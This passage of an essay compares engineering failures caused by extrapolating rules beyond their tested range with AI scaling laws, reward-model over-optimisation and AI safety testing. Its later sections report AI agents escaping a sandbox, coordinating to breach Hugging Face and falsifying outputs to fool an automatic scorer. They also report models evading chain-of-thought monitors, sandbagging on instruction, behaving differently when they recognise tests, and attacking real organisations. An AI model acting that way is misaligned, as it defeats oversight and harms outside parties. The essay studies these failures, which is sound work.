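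One of his clearest cases of ordinary error is the Second Narrows Bridge in Vancouver, which collapsed during construction in 1958 and killed 18 people. An engineer checking steel beams in a temporary support divided the load by the whole cross-section of a beam instead of only its web, the upright plate in the middle. This halved the calculated stress, and he left out stiffeners that the beams needed. The engineer and the senior colleague who checked his work were among the dead.

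But human error and extrapolation can overlap. An engineer who uses a rule without checking its limits has made a mistake that an observer could classify as either. Szlapka's latticing was a design error, but it was harder to detect because nobody had experience with columns of that size. Lack of research and inadequate models for calculation scored nearly as high as construction error, which suggests that missing knowledge was common even where new structural behaviour was uncommon.

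The scores are also much less precise than they look. Blockley assigned them himself, in hindsight, and warned that others might judge the same accidents quite differently. He also used only failures important enough to have their own inquiry reports. More than half involved temporary supports, box girders, brittle steel or a type of concrete that lost strength with age. A random sample would probably have included many more fires and floods.

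A later survey of nearly 150 collapses and other serious structural problems, *Analysis of Events in Recent Structural Failures*, also found a wide range of causes. The main ones were external events, such as vehicles or vessels striking bridges, and deficiencies in construction and design. Extrapolation is therefore unlikely to explain most structural failures. Sibly and Walker's evidence supports a narrower claim about the one kind of failure Sibly had set out to study.

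### What the cases establish

A single collapse can prove that a rule is unsafe under some conditions, however many times it has succeeded. The five cases are therefore good evidence that a rule with a long record of success can still fail outside its tested range. They also show that engineers can follow accepted practice competently and miss the danger, as the investigators found at Tacoma, but they do not show how often this happens.

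The cases are less useful for predicting which structure will fail next. Blockley recommends looking for a large step change in a structure's basic proportions, but he acknowledges that nobody knows which proportions affect a new failure mode until someone has seen it. Length, for example, mattered for boiler flues but not for the shell. Walker raised a related objection to Blockley's scores, arguing that designers assessing these projects before the accidents would have given quite different answers.

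Warnings are also easier to recognise afterwards. The Tacoma bridge bounced before it collapsed, but the Golden Gate also moved in the wind and still stands, as do many cable-stayed bridges whose cables vibrated. Unexpected movement is still a good reason to investigate, because it shows the designer's calculations have left something out. Blockley advised testing a physical model in such cases, and paying for research when existing knowledge was inadequate. This would have cost little compared with a bridge.

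## AI scaling laws as empirical rules

An AI scaling law is a curve that relates a language model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training. Developers fit the curve to models they have already trained. They depend on such curves because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once.

A language model calculates how a text is likely to continue. To train one, developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

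Prediction error, which researchers call loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For a single token, the error is 0 if *p* is 1, 0.69 if *p* is one-half and 2.30 if *p* is one-tenth. The average cannot fall to zero on ordinary text, because nobody can be certain which word will follow "She opened the".

### The scaling-law formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

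error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

- *N* is the number of parameters.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make.
- *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra error from the model's limited size. The constant *A* sets how large this error is, and *α* sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra error from limited training, with *B* and *β* playing the same roles.

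Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model or more text, but not both.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants to *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. The table applies them to Gopher and Chinchilla, two models trained with about the same computing power.

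| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable error | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Error from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Error from limited training | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total predicted error | 2.000 | 1.974 |

The smaller model has the lower error. The difference looks tiny. It raises the typical probability assigned to the correct token from 13.5 to 13.9 per cent, but even a perfect predictor would reach only about 16 per cent.

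For a fixed computing budget, the error is lowest when *αA*/*N*^*α* equals *βB*/*D*^*β*, because one per cent more parameters then helps as much as one per cent more text. For Chinchilla, both quantities are 0.028. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, so one per cent more text would have helped almost three times as much as one per cent more parameters. The condition for lowest error also implies that the best model size grows as the computing budget raised to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*), or 0.51.

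### A fitted rule that misled developers

Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. As compute budgets grow, this estimate and the later one lead to very different model sizes.

| Increase in computing power | Model size, power of 0.73 | Text, power of 0.27 | Model size and text, power of 0.5 each |
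|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 830 times | 12 times | 100 times |

The 0.73 figure came from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The law nevertheless influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and of several later models. Developers made these models very large and trained them on little text for their size. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter, Gopher had 1.1 and Megatron-Turing NLG had 0.5, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

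Hoffmann's team compared the two rules on a small compute budget. They trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the older law recommended, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the size theirs did. The smaller model finished with the lower error. They then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, so this comparison isolates the effect of the scaling rule less well than the first.

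Chinchilla was itself an extrapolation. It was more than four times the size of any model in the fit, and its training used almost 200 times the compute of the largest fixed budget the team had compared. The team tested the fitted rule by building the model, and the rule worked this time.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of training, but the earlier study had used one long schedule for every run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by reproducing the older law and correcting its method one step at a time. It analysed more than 900 training runs. On one of its two datasets, the power changed as follows.

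| Method | Power for model size |
|---|---|
| Older method, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Also count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also match the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

Matching the fall in learning rate made little difference, and the final row reaches 0.5 without any fall. The warm-up, the opening stage of training when the learning rate gradually rises, mattered more. In the older study it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to use more text than they needed just to get past it. This made the ideal amount of text seem to grow slowly with the budget and the ideal model size seem to grow fast.

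*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of the gap to the embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. The 2020 study did not count them. Pearce and Song estimate that a model with 1 million other parameters has nearly 5 million embedding parameters, while a model with 1 billion others has only about 47 million. Doubling a small model's total from 5.7 million to 11.5 million parameters quadruples the count without embeddings, from 1 million to 4 million. When Pearce and Song left out the embeddings and restricted the newer law to small models, it gave a power of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants.

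The three-cause explanation is more complete. It rests on much larger experiments and explains why the 2020 study first measured 0.88 and reached 0.73 only after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text in each training step. Both explanations involve effects that are large in small models and fade in big ones. In the first section's wooden rods, the neglected effect grew with size, but there too a curve fitted to small examples had the wrong slope for large ones.

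The quality of the fit did not reveal the older law's error. On a standard measure of fit, where 1 is perfect, the reproduced older law scored 0.999 and the corrected one 0.997. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings because this made their curves cleaner.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reported its tested range and warned that, without a theory, it was hard to know when to trust the laws. It estimated that its equations had to fail by about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, because the error predicted from computing power would then fall below what the amount of text allowed. The paper said this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. Gopher used 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within that margin.

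### What the mistake cost

Pearce and Song write that the discrepancy led to "vast amounts of compute" being used inefficiently. According to the formula, when computing power is divided optimally between model size and training text, the part of the error above *E* is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.178. A well-proportioned model could therefore have matched Gopher's predicted error with roughly half of Gopher's computing power. Running Gopher would also take about four times as many operations per token as running Chinchilla, because the number of operations grows with the number of parameters.

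Developers now often deliberately train small models on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run for years afterwards.

Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the newer law too. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart, and the original constants fitted them badly. One cause was rounding *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raised the error from limited training by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The fitting software had also stopped too early. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the original team's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice still holds.

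*Skaling* (2026) shows how much the choice of formula can matter outside the fitted range. The Chinchilla formula and a newer alternative fitted one set of training runs almost equally well, with scores of 0.995 and 0.998. When the researchers extrapolated to larger models, the Chinchilla formula's error was three times the alternative's. When they fitted both formulas to a different selection of runs and extrapolated furthest, its error was six times the alternative's.

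### Prediction error and abilities

A scaling law predicts how well a model guesses the next token, but users care whether the model can write a working program or answer a medical question. Chinchilla had lower prediction error than Gopher and did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It was about as likely as Gopher to produce toxic language. Lower prediction error therefore usually came with greater ability, but it was a poor predictor of any one skill or of how the model would behave.

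One reason is that many tasks require several correct steps in a row. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model improves steadily at the individual steps of a task, it can seem to gain the ability to do the whole task suddenly. Someone who had tested only weak models might conclude that the task was out of reach.

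In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published attempts to predict task performance from smaller models. They found a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and small changes in the experiment could alter the trend completely. Porian and colleagues call such prediction an open problem, and note that the smooth patterns may break down when developers train a finished model further for a particular task.

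### Why scaling laws might hold

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the shape of the curves. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most useful. Each later skill applies to fewer tokens, so the error falls more and more slowly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the observation that a model represents more features of language than it has room to keep apart. The features interfere with one another, but less so in a wider model.

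These explanations can produce curves of the right shape, but the numerical values are harder to derive. Hoffmann and colleagues note that simple theories suggest values near one-half for both *α* and *β*, well above the 0.34 and 0.28 they measured. Other theorists have derived the equal growth of model size and training text, but only for systems much simpler than real language models. Developers still cannot use these theories to calculate where a new model's curve will bend. Fairbairn had the same difficulty with his formula for boiler flues.

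### METR's trend in task length

Forecasters can avoid the problem of prediction error by fitting a curve directly to abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This length has grown roughly exponentially. If it doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(730/*T*) in two years, so a two-year forecast depends heavily on *T*.

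METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A fit that starts earlier gives 207 days.

| Period of the fit | Doubling time (days) | Growth in two years | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching further back | 207 | 12 times | 12 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 48 times | 48 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 | About 300 times | About 300 hours |

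Three hundred hours is more than seven working weeks. Fitting the trend to a longer period includes more models, but requires assuming that progress in 2020 and 2025 had the same causes. A trend fitted to a shorter period may reflect a real change in methods, or just a few unusually good models. The data alone are not enough to determine which period is right.

Early results favoured the faster trend. METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 3½ hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, at about 12 hours. Starting from GPT-5, the slower trend would have reached about 6½ hours by then, and the faster trend would have reached nearly 15. This is only one comparison, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

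### Coveney and Succi's wall

Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that language models improve so slowly with scale that larger ones will never be reliable enough for science. If error falls as *X*^−*α*, halving it requires 2^(1/*α*) times as much *X*, whether *X* is computing power, training text or parameters.

| Type of error | *α* | Increase needed to halve it |
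|---|---|---|
| Error from random sampling in a scientific simulation | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Language model, avoidable error only, by computing power | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Language model, rounded value used in the wall argument | 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| Language model, total error by computing power, 2020 law | 0.05 | About 1 million times |

They offer GPT-4.5 as an example. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-4o, which suggests that it was a much larger model. They judge that it wrote better than GPT-4o but was not substantially better at mathematics or science.

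The arithmetic is correct, and the returns are small under any version of the law. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that doubling a model's size or its text lowers the error by only a few per cent. But the difficulty of reducing the error further depends on the formula. The 2020 law includes no unavoidable error, so it treats all error as removable. Under the corrected 2022 formula, no amount of computing power could halve Chinchilla's error of 1.97, because 1.82 of it comes from the unpredictability of text. Halving the remaining 0.15 would take a 49-fold increase in computing power, which is expensive but far less than a million-fold one.

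The argument has a more serious gap. Coveney and Succi themselves point out that prediction error is not a true measure of a model's accuracy, and that pushing it too low may even make the answers worse. They conclude that a falling error curve does not prove success, but by the same reasoning, a slow fall does not prove that abilities are improving slowly.

Results since then contradict the claim of a general wall. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 a year that Epoch measured for the whole period since September 2024.

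These scores are consistent with the narrower claim that size alone brings poor returns. Developers have also improved their training methods, for example by rewarding models for working through problems step by step, and the index cannot separate the two effects. Increasing size may therefore have hit a wall while developers make progress with other methods. A higher average also does not show that a model is dependable enough for scientific work.

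### Garland's comparison with Tacoma Narrows

In December 2025, Garland compared AI scaling with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The bridge's designers calculated static loads but left out flutter. Similarly, a scaling law describes one quantity and leaves out everything else about how a model behaves.

The capability results of 2026 show no sudden break, but this is weak evidence against the comparison. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge bounced visibly in the wind for months, but it supported the weight of its traffic until the morning it collapsed. A record of traffic loads alone would have shown nothing wrong. Similarly, a capability index could keep rising despite a failure that its tests do not measure.

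The comparison with Tacoma works less well for the scaling law. The engineers' rule at Tacoma was about safety, so the bridge fell when the rule failed. A scaling law is about performance for a given cost. When the 2020 law turned out to be wrong, GPT-3 and Gopher kept working, but they were worse than they could have been for the same money. A closer parallel is the use of Fairbairn's formula on long flues, which wasted iron without making boilers weaker.

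If the capability curve flattens, developers and their investors could lose large sums on data centres built for models that disappoint, but this would not injure the people using the models.

A curve that bends upward could be more dangerous than one that flattens, because people would have less time to prepare. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent in June 2023, but Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent in March 2022. A company that expected 12-fold growth in task length and got 300-fold growth would have a much more capable system than it had planned for, and might still rely on precautions designed for a weaker one. If those precautions failed, the result would be much more like a bridge collapse, because people could be hurt.

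## AI safety measures used beyond the conditions in which they were tested

Developers can test a safety measure only on models that already exist, but they often keep using it on more capable ones. Researchers have quantified one way such a measure can fail in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models to give answers that people prefer.

### Training against a stand-in for human judgement

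Having people judge every answer a model gives during training would cost too much. Developers instead show people pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences by scoring each answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

A reward model is an empirical rule, because it is based on past judgements and nobody can fully explain how it reaches a score. Its tested range is the kind of answer that people compared. Training pushes the language model towards answers that score well, and these become less and less like the ones people compared.

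In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising a language model against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and then optimised a language model against each of the smaller models.

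The study used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, software repeatedly adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the score. With both methods, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

### Locating the peak

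To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, Gao and his colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more the model's answers differ from those it gave originally. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted formulas are

true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

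true score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant *α* sets the gain from optimisation, *β* sets the loss from too much of it, and the original model scores 0.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n* sampling, the slope is *α* − 2*βd*, so the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is *α* − *β* − *β* ln *d*, so the gain peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

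The table shows best-of-*n* sampling with the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25. The small reward model's score is assumed to be 1.2*d* because Gao and colleagues found that this score eventually rose roughly in proportion to *d*.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Reward model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
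| About 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

A developer who saw only the reward model's score would prefer choosing from 22,000 answers to choosing from 150, although choosing from 22,000 gives a result no better than choosing from 6.

The researchers mainly attribute the fall to extrapolation. If the longer answer was usually better in the pairs that people compared, the reward model may learn to favour length. Optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in those pairs, and so long that extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

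The formula for best-of-*n* sampling extrapolated better. The researchers chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This was a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because *d* rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Using a larger language model did not make the problem worse. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score at almost the same KL divergence. Larger reward models were more robust, and *β* fell smoothly as they grew. But the comparison covered only two sizes of language model, and none of the models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and his colleagues warned that their formulas might break down for models that could.

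Developers can also collect new human judgements as training proceeds. If they divide reinforcement learning into *k* equal stages and train a fresh reward model for each, the formula gives an extra true score of *βd* ln *k*. The distance to the peak and its height are both multiplied by *k*. The calculation assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same at every stage, and it must fail if the stages become too short. Retraining works because each new reward model is trained on the kind of answers the language model now gives, which extends the tested range.

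### How much human judgement is enough

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

Gao's team found that more comparisons helped but could not describe the effect with a simple formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve. The average gain in true score can be no more than

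*σ*√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

Here *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, *σ* is the spread of the true scores, and *p* is the fraction of all answers relevant to a particular question. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. A model can therefore do little better than pick the best of those, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

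If *p* is one in a hundred, 10,000 comparisons support a *K* of about 5.3 and a gain of at most 3.3*σ*. A million comparisons support a *K* of about 9.9 and a gain of at most 4.5*σ*. Once *K* passes the supported value, further optimisation cannot raise this limit on the gain and may lower the true score. A developer must roughly square the number of relevant comparisons to double the supported *K*.

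Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. They also note that researchers, including Huang and colleagues in 2025, have reduced over-optimisation by combining several reward models or cautiously adjusting the scores.

All these experiments used a model as the judge. Real people add another source of error, because they sometimes prefer an answer that only appears good.

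### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have another model read it for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. This works only if the monitored model writes down the relevant reasoning.

OpenAI found in tests that earlier reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, which made it harder for them to hide anything there. The technology site Gizmodo reports that OpenAI had also used chain-of-thought monitoring to reduce misbehaviour. Several OpenAI researchers nevertheless helped write a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

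GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast reports that this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the safety report published with Astra, as finding "significantly lower" monitorability at most lengths of output.

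When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, the company's monitors did not detect it. Astra also sometimes evaded them when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. These tests show what Astra can do under instruction, which is weak evidence about what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

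OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, but the count depends on how much misbehaviour the monitors detect.

| | Serious violations | Share that monitors catch | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Newer model, better behaved | 50 | 90% | 45 |
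| Newer model, harder to monitor | 100 | 45% | 45 |

The numbers in this table are invented, and the truth is probably between the last two rows. OpenAI's monitors also read a model's actions, which are harder to disguise than its reasoning. Other tests, on web browsing and office work, also found fewer harmful actions.

Monitorability fell because the monitors relied on a weakness of earlier models that Astra has to a lesser degree, not because anyone had set them up wrongly. OpenAI found this by testing the model before release, much as Fairbairn found the weakness of long flues by crushing tubes in an engine-house. The company has since extended monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates software tools, and says that developers need ways to check a model that do not depend on its chain of thought.

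### The Hugging Face incident

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems. They run these tests in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and the developer's other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the sandbox was meant to prevent unauthorised network traffic while letting models install software through a shared internal service. The company chose these controls "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". The controls did not allow for models that could find unknown flaws in the shared service and pass their discoveries to one another.

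The models were running as agents, meaning they could use software tools and work on a task for a long time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that was unusually persistent. Greenblatt (2026), in the same report, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity.

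Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 (22 per cent) of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work for longer.

This was partly a case of over-optimisation. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for completing tasks in ways the designers had not intended, and that the research model probed its surroundings more often as training went on. An automatic score was used as a proxy for doing the task properly, and training raised that score by encouraging agents to cheat.

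Extrapolation is a better explanation for the first breaches than for the attack itself, because OpenAI had two months of warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get around the network limits and start leaving one another notes. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. At about this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents. |
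| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test in which agents are misusing the shared service. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the shared service unavailable. Investigators find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it. |
| 7 July | After making repairs, OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet by another route. |
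| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack. |

By July, the sandbox had already failed against these kinds of agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not realise how much the messages between agents mattered. It says its present chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. As at Quebec, better organisation might have prevented the worst of the damage even though the engineers had not foreseen the problem.

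The tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In later experiments, the usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the same test. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but the experiments were early and OpenAI ran them itself. METR's agreement with the company did not cover how well the safeguards worked, so the explanation of why they failed also comes from OpenAI.

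### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations. These runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

Ordinary misconfiguration explains these cases much better than extrapolation does. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The models did not have to defeat any barrier, and they used only basic attacks. Anthropic says checking the connections beforehand or watching the test records as they came in could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

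Leaving a sandbox with an open connection became more dangerous as models became more capable, because a weaker model could do little with the connection. Anthropic observes that developers can no longer assume a test is low-risk just because its targets are all fictional.

Of the three models involved in separate incidents, the newest behaved best. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A later research model had already broken in when it realised that its target was real, but it then stopped without prompting. Anthropic cautions that these incidents are not a controlled comparison.

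### When models outgrow the tests

METR's measurements of task length become unreliable above 16 hours because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. If a test had five very long tasks and a model completed them all, evaluators could not tell whether the model was fairly unreliable or almost perfect, because a model that succeeds on 55 per cent of such tasks would complete all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With fifty tasks, a perfect score would rule out success rates below about 94 per cent at the same level of confidence.

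METR configured its tests correctly and has published the limit of their range. The risk is that people will use a test that no longer has tasks hard enough for a model as evidence that the model has stopped improving, or to decide which precautions it needs.

Safety tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently because it knows that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models increasingly recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2 per cent. A successor that misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 95 per cent of tests will have a measured rate of only 0.5 per cent. The model under test would then differ from the one in service, as did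 the Comet test cabin that an earlier proof test had strengthened.

Anthropic's incidents show that a model's belief about whether it is in a test can affect what it does. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its planned attack was "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but it went ahead after deciding that the internet was simulated. This belief made the model behave worse, so a test can exaggerate the danger as well as hide it.

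Agents may also tamper with the record of a test. METR found that agents had falsified some of the outputs in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records it examined from the Hugging Face incident. All the examples were small and easy to notice. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and, according to Greenblatt's summary, rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

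### Measures that held or improved

Some safety measures have improved as models have become more capable. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly better than Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Astra is also better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models, which shows whether known weaknesses have returned. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which extend the tested range.

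In system cards published in 2026, developers also rated the risk from misaligned models as low. These ratings deserve some weight because developers have more access to their models than anyone else and can combine many kinds of evidence. The ratings are weaker where they rely on a monitor that the model can evade or a test that it can recognise. They also depend on the developer's judgement about which dangers to look for.

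In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude act as a researcher and look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Claude found an improvement for all ten without making the models less capable. According to Anthropic, Claude closed 85 per cent of the safety gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

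A method that Claude chose for its high test scores could have been another case of over-optimisation. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues also used tests that Claude had not been optimising for, including a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. The best methods worked on those tests too.

The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those Claude had used to develop them. This is good evidence that a safety measure can work somewhat beyond its tested range. However, 4.7 times is a small increase in size for AI models. Developers applied the 2020 scaling law to a model more than a hundred times as large as any used for its estimate of the best model size, and a fix that works on models 4.7 times as large could still fail when the increase is a hundredfold.

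## Whether scaling unexplained AI methods carries the same risk

The argument that scaling AI is dangerous in the way that the boilers and bridges were has four premises:

- People who cannot explain why a method works do not know in advance where it will stop working.
- Scaling an AI system takes its methods into conditions where nobody has tested them.
- In engineering, moves of this kind have exposed effects that designers had left out, and people died.
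- AI development resembles those cases in the ways that matter.

If all four are true, larger AI systems may fail seriously in ways their developers do not expect. The argument is stronger for safety measures than for capability, because people can be hurt when a safety measure fails, whereas the main cost of a failed scaling law is money.

### Where the comparison comes from

Nancy Leveson, then a computer scientist at the University of Washington, compared software to early steam engines in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; new version 1994; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). She observed that engineers learned quickly about heat and the action of steam in the cylinder, but slowly about boilers, which were the part that exploded. They added safety valves and soft-metal plugs without understanding what caused the explosions,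 so these devices did not solve the problem. She thought software engineering was similarly lagging behind computer hardware. Programmers could at least read that software, which they had written line by line, but nobody can read a language model's parameters this way.

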